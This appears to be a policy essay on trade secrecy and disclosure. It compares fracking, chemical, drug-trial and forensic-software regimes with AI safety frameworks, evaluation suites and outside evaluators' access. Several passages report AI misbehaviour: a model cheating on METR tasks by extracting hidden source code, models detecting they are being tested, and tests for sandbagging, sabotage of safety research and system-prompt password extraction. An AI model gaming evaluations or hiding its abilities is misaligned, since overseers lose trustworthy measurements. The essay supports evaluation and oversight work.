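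Rules about what a framework must contain might address this problem, which rules about redactions do not. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. From January 2027, New York's attorney general will be able to argue that a vague framework breaks the law even if the company has redacted nothing.

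## What happened when other industries had to disclose despite secrecy claims?

AI disclosure laws are too recent for anyone to have measured their effects, so the better evidence comes from older industries. Drilling companies, chemical manufacturers, drug companies and makers of forensic software all argued that disclosure would reveal their secrets to competitors. Governments or courts made each of them disclose at least part of the information anyway.

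### How much did fracking companies withhold?

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, extracts oil and gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure until it cracks. Some of the chemicals are toxic, and people living near wells worried about their water. In 2010 Wyoming began requiring companies to disclose the ingredients, and by 2015 every state with significant fracking had a similar law. Most companies file a form for each well with FracFocus, an online registry. In nearly every state they may withhold a chemical's name as a trade secret, though they still report the quantity.

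*Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting* (Konschnik and Dayalu, 2016) examined 96,449 disclosure forms filed between March 2011 and April 2015. Companies withheld 16.5 per cent of ingredients from 2013, up from 11 per cent in a government analysis of the previous two years, according to Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?* Harvard Law School's *Disclosures on fracking lacking, study finds* reports that the researchers had expected legal duties to produce more complete forms. Withholding rose instead, and differences between state laws did not seem to affect it.

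Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi (2020), in *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18*, found a similar withholding rate, 18 per cent, across 108,137 forms. The average form listed about 35 ingredients and withheld the identities of six. Underhill, Allison and colleagues (2024), in *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids*, found that the share of forms with at least one secret ingredient rose from 79.3 per cent in 2014 to 87.5 per cent in 2022. Anyone trying to trace contamination needs the whole list, and a single withheld entry can stand for several chemicals.

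Underhill and colleagues describe state oversight of these claims as limited or absent, so we can't tell from the totals how many claims would survive a challenge. Some claims look doubtful. Companies marked certain ingredients as proprietary and then named them elsewhere on the same form, including ethylene glycol, a common antifreeze ingredient. They also claimed secrecy more often for the grains that hold the cracks open, which are traditionally sand. These examples suggest overclaiming but don't prove it, because some of the grains have new coatings that may deserve protection and the names on the forms are not always accurate.

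A change to the registry's form tested the companies' main argument for secrecy. The traditional form lists each product with its ingredients, which could help a rival reconstruct the product. The alternative form lists products and ingredients separately, so readers can see every chemical in the well without knowing which product it came from. Konschnik and Dayalu found that withholding was four times lower on the alternative forms, but few companies had used them.

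FracFocus made the separate lists its default in 2016. In the first full quarter afterwards, companies withheld at least one chemical on 76 per cent of the new forms, compared with 93 per cent of traditional ones. By the last quarter of 2018, the new forms no longer had an advantage, with 88 per cent incomplete compared with 85 per cent of traditional ones. The early users had probably been unusually willing to disclose. Companies may also have feared revealing a single unusual ingredient, which the new format doesn't hide. Trickey and colleagues counted a form as incomplete whether it was missing one chemical or ten, so they could have missed smaller improvements. Even so, most companies did not publish complete lists of chemicals when given a format designed to protect their recipes.

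### Did disclosure make fracking cleaner?

Water quality seems to have improved despite the gaps. In *Internalizing Externalities*, Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025) studied 154,324 wells in 16 states, using water measurements from 2006 to 2019. They tracked four salts that are highly concentrated in fracking wastewater and compared watersheds with fracking to nearby ones without it, before and after each state's disclosure law took effect.

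Salt concentrations fell by 9 to 14 per cent. There were fewer spills, and companies reported using a smaller share of hazardous chemicals. Salt concentrations did not fall significantly in watersheds with only conventional drilling, which the laws did not cover, so a general improvement in water quality is unlikely to explain the drop.

The salts come mostly from deep underground, not from the fracking fluid, so new fluid recipes cannot explain the change either. Bonetti and colleagues attribute it to more careful handling of wastewater under public pressure. After the laws took effect, local newspapers ran more stories about fracking's environmental effects, campaign groups gained volunteers, and protests became more common. Salt levels fell further in places that already had a local newspaper or environmental group. Chicago Booth's *When Fracking Chemicals Are Disclosed, Consumers Take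 Note* describes research which found that people also bought more bottled water once companies had to name toxic chemicals.

Much of this pressure did not depend on revealing trade secrets. When a company withholds the names of several chemicals, its form still gives the well's location, its operator and the dates of the work. Salt concentrations fell by about 12 per cent in states that made trade secret exemptions harder to get and by about 6 per cent in the others, but that difference could be due to chance. Filing deadlines mattered more. Concentrations fell by about 14 per cent in states that required prompt disclosure and by less than 2 per cent in states that allowed more time. A disclosure law that exempts trade secrets can apparently still do some good, as long as people can use the other information while it is current.

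### Did rivals copy what they saw?

Drilling companies had warned, correctly, that competitors would copy their mixtures. *Learning by Viewing?* (Fetter, Steck and colleagues, 2018) tested the claim in Pennsylvania. Companies there had to report their ingredients to the state from early 2011, but outsiders could not easily see the reports until a public disclosure rule took effect in April 2012. The researchers obtained the earlier reports, partly through public records requests, so they knew what companies had been using before rivals could look it up.

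Once a well's chemical ingredients were public, other companies used mixtures more like that well's in their later wells. Researchers compared 4,862 wells in pairs and scored the similarity of each pair's chemicals from 0 to 1. A pair scored about 0.67 if 80 per cent of each fluid consisted of chemicals that were also in the other.

Wells yielded more gas when their mixtures resembled those that productive competitors had disclosed. The researchers estimated the output of an otherwise average well drilled by one operator, Hunt, in the north-east of the state. The well would yield 403 thousand cubic feet of gas per foot in its first six months if its mixture had little in common with the disclosed ones, and 520 thousand, or 29 per cent more, if it had much in common with them. Similarity to wells whose ingredients were not yet public brought no measurable gain. This is good evidence that companies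 learned from the registry and did not simply arrive at the same methods independently. Contractors who worked for several companies had already spread some of this knowledge, but disclosure spread more.

The companies had also warned that they would innovate less. Fetter and colleagues counted a well as experimental if its mixture did not fit any group of similar mixtures among the 1,000 most recent wells. The share of experimental wells fell from 6.6 per cent before public disclosure to 3.8 per cent afterwards. The fall was especially large among the most productive companies, whose experiments rivals copied most often.

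The evidence for copying is stronger than the evidence for lost innovation. The evidence that experiments fell comes from a before-and-after comparison in a single state, and companies might have experimented less anyway as they learned which mixtures worked. But the companies had predicted the fall, and it happened even though they could withhold trade secrets. Rivals could see how much of each disclosed chemical a company had used and, from separate reports, how much gas the well had produced. Society also gained from the copying, because better methods spread and wells became more productive. Fetter and colleagues leave open whether that gain outweighed the loss.

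### Making chemical companies justify their claims

The Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals, used to let companies mark information as confidential and wait for the EPA to object. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that about 95 per cent of notices for new chemicals contained information claimed as confidential. The EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of them. This suggests that companies made claims they had no intention of defending, though it doesn't show that most claims were false, because the agency presumably chose weak ones to challenge.

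In 2016, Congress changed the law to require companies to justify most secrecy claims about chemicals when they make them. The EPA must review claims that hide the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of other claims. Most claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. Health and safety studies generally get no protection, except for details that would reveal how a company makes a chemical or the proportions in a mixture.

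Most secret chemical identities stayed secret through the first stage of this reform. In 2019 the EPA listed 40,655 chemicals in active use, of which about 7,800 had confidential identities. In 2021 it named 390 chemicals that it expected to lose their confidential status because companies had not maintained the claim. The EPA had not examined and rejected these claims, so the figures don't show how often claims fail review.

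A review of secrecy claims also depends on the regulator asking the right questions. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had wrongly failed to ask companies whether a competitor could readily identify a chemical by reverse engineering, which would defeat a secrecy claim. The EPA then added questions about this.

### Publishing clinical trial reports

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new medicines for the EU, went further and decided for itself what companies could keep secret. In October 2016 it began publishing the clinical study reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. Each report is the company's full account of a trial and can run to thousands of pages. A company can propose to redact commercially confidential passages, but it must justify each one, and the EMA decides whether to accept the redaction.

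In the first year, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published about 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines. It accepted 24 per cent of the commercial redactions that companies proposed, and the accepted redactions appeared on only about 0.01 per cent of the pages. Companies had therefore asked to hide far more than they could justify to a specialist regulator, although the EMA's figures don't show whether its staff ever rejected a valid claim.

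Drug companies also went to court over reports that the EMA planned to release to people who had asked for them. PTC Therapeutics argued that the whole report on a trial of Translarna, its drug for a muscle-wasting disease, was confidential. The EMA had agreed to redact only some passages. In January 2020 the EU's highest court ruled against PTC, although one of the court's advisers had recommended a general presumption of confidentiality for such reports. The court held that a company must explain specifically how releasing a passage would harm its commercial interests.

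Full trial reports can change what doctors know about a drug. In 2014, researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, used them to reassess the flu drug Tamiflu, which governments had stockpiled at great expense. They found that it shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours but found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Roche, the drug's maker, disputed their conclusions, and other researchers could check the argument because they could read the same reports.

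Drug companies have a protection that drilling companies lacked, because EU law limits the most direct way for competitors to profit from their trial reports. For eight years after the EU approves a new medicine, a competitor cannot rely on the original company's trial data to get its own version approved, even if it has read the data. The EMA's terms also forbid commercial use of the reports, though competitors may still learn from them how to design a trial.

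The process takes a lot of work. The EMA suspended most publication in late 2018 because Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and it began resuming regular publication only in September 2023.

### Letting defence experts read source code

American criminal courts have dealt with trade secrecy claims by allowing confidential inspection. Some forensic programs analyse DNA from several people and calculate how strongly it links a suspect to the crime. Their makers often treat the source code as a trade secret.

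In *State v. Pickett* (2021), prosecutors in New Jersey relied on a program called TrueAllele in a murder case. Its maker, Cybergenetics, offered to let the defence's expert see the code under strict conditions, including a $1 million penalty for breaching confidentiality. The company also argued that the review would be impractical because reading the program's 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take more than eight years. An appeals court ordered prosecutors to provide the code under a protective order, in which a judge limits how the expert can use and share it. The court reasoned that a judge could not properly assess the program's reliability if nobody independent of the company had examined it.

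Earlier inspections explain the court's concern. In 2016 a federal judge let a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, examine the Forensic Statistical Tool, a DNA program that New York City's medical examiner had developed. Adams found that it sometimes discarded data in a way its developers had not publicly described, and he questioned whether it worked correctly. The medical examiner's office defended the program. Prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence in that case. In 2017 the judge lifted the protective order on the code at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which then published it. The program belonged to the city, but a private company might fear the same outcome.

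Inspection does not always discredit a program. In 2008 New Jersey's Supreme Court considered two reviews of the source code in a breath-testing machine used on drivers. It found the machine reliable enough for use in court, but ordered a fix for a programming error that could affect some results. Testing is still needed after the code is read, because a program with no obvious mistakes can still use a poor statistical model.

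### How closely does AI resemble these cases?

Like the drilling companies in Pennsylvania, AI developers are still experimenting, and their rivals can see the results, in this case a model's scores on public tests. If a developer published the exact proportions of its training data, rivals could compare them with those scores and copy what worked. Safety frameworks and general data summaries contain much less detail, so the fracking evidence is a better argument against requiring developers to publish training methods than against requiring them to publish risk assessments.

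AI methods change quickly, whereas the identity of an industrial chemical can stay valuable for decades. Disclosing an AI method after a delay might therefore protect the developer's advantage. Fetter and colleagues found that drilling companies gained most when their wells resembled their best competitors' recent wells, which suggests that old recipes were worth less. But water quality improved most in states that required prompt disclosure. A warning about a dangerous model is also of little use after people have stopped using it, so delayed disclosure suits training methods better than findings about risk.

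The hazards of AI are also harder to define. Toxicologists know how to test a named chemical, though they often have not done so. Trickey and colleagues cite an EPA finding that 986 of 1,084 fracking chemicals lacked the evidence needed to set a safe long-term dose. With AI, experts disagree about which tests would reveal a catastrophic risk, so outsiders need to see the method behind a result as well as the result.

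California and New York let AI developers judge their own redactions, which is closer to fracking disclosure than to the EMA's approach. Hattingh notes that several states can contest fracking companies' secrecy claims, and that federal law on hazardous chemicals lets the public petition for a challenge. But how much fracking companies withheld did not seem to vary with the legal requirements, so a power to challenge claims may achieve little if officials rarely use it. The EU's AI Office sees its signatories' full documents, as the EMA sees drug companies' reports, but it does not decide line by line what the public can read.

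Forensic software is the closest comparison to an unpublished evaluation suite, because an expert can examine either one in confidence. However, a court can exclude DNA evidence if the prosecution refuses to let the defence examine the program used to analyse it, while an AI developer can usually refuse an outside evaluator and still sell its model.

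## Why are evaluation suites kept secret, and what does that cost?

A developer may have good reasons for withholding an evaluation suite that are unrelated to competition. A test stops measuring ability once models have trained on its answers, and some tests contain dangerous knowledge. There are also commercial reasons, since a suite is expensive to write and can reveal what its owner is working on. These reasons justify keeping a suite from different people, though they are often conflated. Trade secret law mainly serves the commercial ones.

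### Validity, hazard and competition

The threat to validity is contamination. A developer can cause it by accident, because it trains models on text from much of the web, which may include published tests. Developers also have a motive to tune their models to well-known tests. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies and found that record scores often take priority over wider social concerns because of commercial and competitive pressures. Validity is therefore a reason to hide questions from anyone who trains models, including the developer's own staff, but not from an auditor who doesn't train them.

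One reason to keep evaluation questions secret is that people could misuse them. A realistic test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may need an answer key that sets out which steps work. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI avoided this problem with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. They chose questions close to dangerous knowledge, removed the sensitive ones and published the rest. Anyone can run that test, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger than success on the dangerous tasks themselves. SecureBio, a nonprofit, instead kept the questions private for its Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work with viruses.

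Developers keep evaluation suites secret partly for competitive reasons, because good tests are hard to write. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that the field has a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful tests of the best models. A rival that obtained a developer's private suite could also see which abilities the developer was trying to improve.

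Of the three reasons for secrecy, competition fits the American definition of a trade secret best. Validity often fits too, because a testing company's product loses its value if developers train on the questions, and a developer could profit from the higher score. Hazard fits poorly because the definition requires economic value, and a recipe for a weapon would be dangerous even if no business could make money from it. The law may protect a hazardous question as part of a costly suite, but it doesn't stop the owner from publishing it.

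An outside evaluator may own the test. A developer that reports its model's score on SecureBio's test, for example, cannot publish the questions even if it wants to. If an evaluator runs a private test through a developer's servers, it reveals every question to the developer, though not the answers, and has to trust the developer not to train on the questions.

### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

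SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, was for a time the standard test of whether a model could do a programmer's work. It contains 500 tasks, each based on a real bug that programmers had fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the repair, and writes its own fix. Automatic checks, which the model cannot see, then test whether the fix works.

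In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, mostly checks that rejected correct work. In one task the checks looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

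Those faults affected about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole test. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent, and the best model had reached 80.9 per cent. The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so faults were probably less common among the other 362.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only" that the instructions did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the software's developers had added this setting in a later version. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task, to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording for some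 tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of one fix, including line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

The two findings have opposite implications for secrecy. The leaked answers are an argument for private tests, although hiding SWE-bench itself would have helped only partly, because the bugs and their fixes were already on public websites. A test-writer who wants uncontaminated questions has to write new ones, and OpenAI concluded that it should invest in tests that experts write privately. For tests published online, it recommended passwords and canary strings. Canary strings are unusual pieces of text that let developers find and remove a test from their training data, so they work only if developers filter for them.

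The faulty checks are an argument for openness. Three experts reviewed every task before publication and still missed the faults. Because the test was public, anyone could compare a rejected answer with the instructions and see that the model was right. Outsiders could also repeat OpenAI's search for memorised answers, which they cannot do with a secret test. But few outsiders can pay six engineers to review each task, so errors in a public test may remain for a long time.

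Preventing leaks also doesn't make a test accurate. OpenAI had recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, partly because models had memorized much less of it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later audited the test's 731 public tasks. Engineers judged 249 of them broken, a largely automated review found 200 broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The errors could lower or raise a model's score, because some checks were too strict and others let incomplete fixes pass.

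Public tests also let outsiders check the scores developers report. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared developers' reported scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions. Google reported 86.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch got 84.8. Mistral reported 48.6 for one of its models, and Epoch got 51.3. Outsiders know that the differences are small enough to be due to chance only because Epoch could run the same questions.

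### FrontierMath and its undisclosed sponsor

Epoch tried the opposite approach with FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days. It announced the test in November 2024 and kept nearly all the problems private. In December, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had supported the project until around then.

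Epoch disclosed the full terms the following month, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could read the questions and solutions except for a set that Epoch was still preparing. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch had asked for permission before the November launch but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

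The contract explains only part of Epoch's silence about its sponsor. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying, yet Epoch acknowledged that it could have told them the sponsor was an AI company. Trade secret law explains even less. The problems themselves may well have been OpenAI's trade secrets, but the contract kept OpenAI's name out of the announcement, whether or not the name would have qualified as a trade secret.

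This harmed outsiders' ability to interpret the score. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but Epoch described the promise as a verbal agreement, so nobody else could inspect it. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's figure was accurate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI had not seen. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. OpenAI's own figure came from a different version of the model, with more computing power and a different selection of problems, so Epoch's result does not show that OpenAI cheated.

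Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part. It also set aside 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. This gives only partial protection, because a company with good mathematicians could solve the problems itself.

Secrecy also helped delay the discovery of errors in the test. When Epoch AI had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time, about 1 in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The following month, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the test, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The true error rate was therefore about eight times the early estimate. Mathematicians outside the project had no chance to find the errors sooner,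 although the models that helped find them also did not exist in 2024.

Even a test that never leaks becomes less useful as models improve. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so Tier 4 can no longer separate the best models. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some FrontierMath problems, and Epoch now states this beside the results.

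Some of Epoch AI's newer tests don't need a secret answer key. One uses 68 mathematics problems that nobody had solved when Epoch chose them. A model writes its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Epoch can publish all the questions because there are no answers to leak, at least until somebody publishes a solution. People can still make errors when they translate a problem into Lean, but outsiders can look for them. The method suits mathematics much better than safety, where a computer often can't confirm that a model's answer was dangerous.

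### Testing a rival's model

Developers can share the results of private tests without handing over the tests. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards so that they would not block the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models.

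Neither company's models did best on every test. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. The Claude models were weaker against some attempts to talk them out of their safety training. Both Claude models matched o3's perfect score on a test of whether a user could extract a password from the system prompt, the kind of attack that OpenEvidence accused its rivals of making. Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models found weaknesses in how they responded to misuse, and included unusual scenarios that OpenAI thought worth adding.

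A private suite written for one company's models can give a misleading picture of another's. In one test of Claude, OpenAI replayed conversations in which its testers had found weaknesses in particular OpenAI models. Claude did well, but it may have had other weaknesses that those conversations did not test. OpenAI also found that its automatic grader had made errors, and in one scenario Claude matched o3 once they were corrected. Readers could learn this because OpenAI chose to report it, along with sample conversations, but they could not rerun the full tests.

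The exercise does show that competitors can share. Two direct rivals let each other look for faults in their models, and each exposed at least some of its test questions to the other, whose servers ran the model being tested. They did so voluntarily and with models already on sale, which is commercially safer than testing unreleased ones. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a further agreement.

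### Giving away the tools

Developers and governments have also published the software they use for testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, released its Inspect framework in 2024. Anthropic built Petri on Inspect, according to The Decoder, and released it in October 2025. Petri uses one AI model to hold simulated conversations with the model under test and another to score those conversations for behaviour such as deception. The Institute used an early version before Petri's release, and later made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research.

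A tool like this stays more useful after publication than a fixed list of questions does, because it can produce new scenarios each time. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes another open tool from Anthropic, in which a researcher names a behaviour and the software writes scenarios to measure how often it occurs. A developer could still train a model to behave well in the kinds of scenarios these tools produce. Models can also often detect that they are being tested. The latest version of Petri is designed to prevent this by using the model's real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it, which outsiders can do fully only if the developer has disclosed both.

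Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside the company would trust Petri's results. This went against the commercial reasons for trade secrecy, since any rival can now use a tool that Anthropic relies on to assess its own models. Anthropic gave up little, because a rival gains better safety tests without learning how Anthropic trains a model to pass them.

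### What an outsider can check when part of a suite stays private

Several arrangements fall between publishing a suite and withholding it. They can be combined, and FrontierMath uses three of them.

| Arrangement | What an outsider can check | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | Whether a model does worse on questions its developer has not seen | That the hidden questions are accurate, equally hard and have not leaked |
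| Sample items | The style, difficulty and accuracy of the samples | That the samples resemble the rest |
| Published method, private items | The instructions, tools, limits and scoring rules | The questions and the answer key |
| Escrow with a third party | Whether an independent body with the full suite confirms the result | That body's competence and independence |
| Delayed release | Everything, once the owner publishes it | The whole result until then |

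Testers can check for contamination by comparing a model's scores on problems its developer has seen with its scores on a held-out set. Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of 250 seen problems and 50 per cent of 50 held-out ones. If the two sets are equally hard, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large, and contamination becomes a serious possibility. With only 50 held-out problems, a gap of 10 points would prove little. Somebody other than the developer also has to keep the held-out set and run the test.

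A sample of problems can reveal a lot about a benchmark's accuracy, but only if an outsider chooses it, because an owner will naturally pick problems it has checked well. Epoch has made 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems public. Twelve problems drawn at random from the uncorrected collection would have included about five with errors, enough to alarm a careful reader.

Publishing the method matters because small choices change scores. The Decoder described tests in which the same model's result on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74 to 80 per cent depending on the settings. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the organisation running ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzles, got 62.7 per cent from GPT-6 Astra with one piece of connecting software and 99.9 per cent with another. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score. Epoch publishes FrontierMath's instructions, computing limits and code,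 so a reader can see how it obtained a score without seeing the problems, but these materials would not have revealed that 42 per cent of the problems had errors.

Missing documentation can leave even specialists unable to judge a test. In October 2026 Epoch began publishing reviews of other organisations' tests. Of the latest eight, it had verified one and found three flawed, but the other four lacked enough information for a verdict (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Some of that information may not be secret, since test-writers often fail to record their methods.

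Escrow would let a third party examine the questions themselves. The owner deposits the suite with the third party, which checks the answer key and either runs the test or watches the developer run it. The owner can also publish a digital fingerprint of the suite, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, so that the owner cannot secretly replace difficult questions later. Escrow addresses all three reasons for secrecy if the third party trains no models, sells no competing product and can store dangerous material safely. The third party's contract would determine how much it could tell the public.

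No such body yet does this for the whole industry. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed a standards organisation that would test advanced models before release. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It could hold private suites from several companies and run each one on every member's models. But companies that found and fund their own examiner would have to show that it can publish results they dislike. The FrontierMath episode is a reason to ask for the funding and access terms at launch.

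Delayed release suits tests that lose their value quickly. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians launched First Proof with ten questions from their own unpublished research. They posted the questions and kept the answers encrypted for about a week before releasing them for anyone to compare. A safety evaluator could publish its results immediately and its questions a year later, when newer tests had replaced them. The owner of a saturated test like FrontierMath's Tier 4 would lose little by publishing it now. Delay helps much less with hazardous questions, because instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous remain harmful after newer models come out.

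## Can outside evaluators work under confidentiality and still report what they find?

Outside evaluators already see much that AI developers do not publish, including unreleased models, private test results and passages cut from safety reports. They sign non-disclosure agreements first, so the developer keeps its trade secrets. How much the public learns depends on what the developer lets evaluators examine and what the agreement permits them to report.

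### What each kind of access can establish

The weakest kind of access, which researchers call black-box access, is what any customer has. The evaluator sends questions to the finished product and reads the answers, without seeing how the model produced them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because it lets the evaluator observe the actual system instead of relying on the developer's description. AI suits this kind of testing because it is easy to ask a model many questions.

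*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for giving evaluators access to more than a model's answers. A tester who sees only answers can find failures but will miss some, and usually cannot explain the ones found. The paper recommended white-box access, which lets the evaluator inspect and alter the model's weights, and "outside-the-box" access to the documents, code and data behind the model. With the weights, a tester can calculate which wording is most likely to defeat a safeguard instead of guessing.

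| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the released system responds with its safeguards on | What it could do with the safeguards off |
| A version without safeguards | The model's underlying abilities | Whether it held back on purpose |
| Raw reasoning traces | Whether the model wrote about cheating, or about being tested | Reasoning it did not write down |
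| Fine-tuning (further training) | What somebody could train the model to do | Why the model behaves as it does |
| Model weights | How the model processes information, and how it stands up to the strongest attacks | How the developer trained it and uses it |
| Internal documents and data | Whether the evidence supports the developer's claims | Whether the documents are complete |
| Staff interviews | Whether daily practice matches the documents | What nobody thought to mention |

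Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can help sabotage a power grid, and the public product refuses all 2,000 tasks. The safeguards evidently work against plain requests. A version without safeguards then completes 600 of the tasks, so the model has the ability and only the safeguards keep it from helping. The evaluator may learn from internal documents that the company's own staff got a similar result months earlier, and from interviews whether anybody acted on it.

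### What developers grant now

Several developers give selected evaluators much more access than the public gets. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers of GPT-5 received early versions of the model and some of OpenAI's own results. Testers in biology and cybersecurity could try the model with and without its safeguards. Several organisations could read its reasoning directly to check for signs that it was deliberately underperforming.

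METR (2026) had similar access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June, and also received OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. The evaluation shows why a score alone can mislead. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of tasks, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

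Evaluators' access can differ between companies even within one study. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI laboratory. The testers, working for the UK AI Security Institute, could read the full reasoning of the three Claude models but not that of GPT-5, so if GPT-5 behaved well in a test, they had less evidence about why.

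Developers sometimes let outsiders review an experiment that the outsiders cannot run themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could retrain them to help with biological or cyber attacks. It did the retraining itself and had outside assessors review the method and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the procedure in response, published which recommendations it had accepted, and explained why it had rejected the others. The reviewers could find flaws in the design, but they had to trust OpenAI's account of what it had run.

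Outsiders can examine a model's weights freely only when the developer publishes them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since 2023, of which METR produced 12 in partnership with a developer. The other three, done without the developer's involvement, cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator who wants to test a closed model before its release has to reach an agreement with the developer.

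Some recent work covers a whole company instead of a single model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. According to its *Updates*, METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents.

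### Who decides what the evaluator may publish?

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. They define confidential information as almost anything the evaluator learns about the company's business or technology during the work, as well as the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the contract. An evaluator may publish non-commercial research if it discloses no confidential information and OpenAI approves the text in writing first. OpenAI says it checks the text for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

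The contracts treat the output of any "non-public" model as confidential, and a version counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it when the evaluator wants to publish. Suppose an early version helps with 30 per cent of the power grid tasks in March, and the version OpenAI releases in June helps with 5 per cent. The evaluator would still need OpenAI's permission to publish the 30 per cent figure after June, because OpenAI never released the early version. The same would apply to a version without safeguards, although its results may be the best evidence of what the model can do.

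Trade secret law has a smaller role in these excerpts. Under one of them, the duty of confidence ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they qualify. An evaluator could probably publish an old model's poor safety score after two years, but might not be able to publish a training method. Because companies replace their models every few months, the wider contractual duty covers most of the period in which a finding is useful.

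OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or in credits for using its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. METR accepts no payment for its assessments. It is funded by donations and refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies, but it does use "significant free tokens" from developers, meaning free use of their models. Large investigations require a lot of computing, so a company that has never paid an evaluator can still make its work difficult by ending the free use.

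Short deadlines can limit an evaluation as much as restricted access does. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers of OpenAI's new models had only days, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. Pressure to release products before competitors is enough to explain the change without trade secrecy, since a developer can protect its secrets equally well during a long evaluation.

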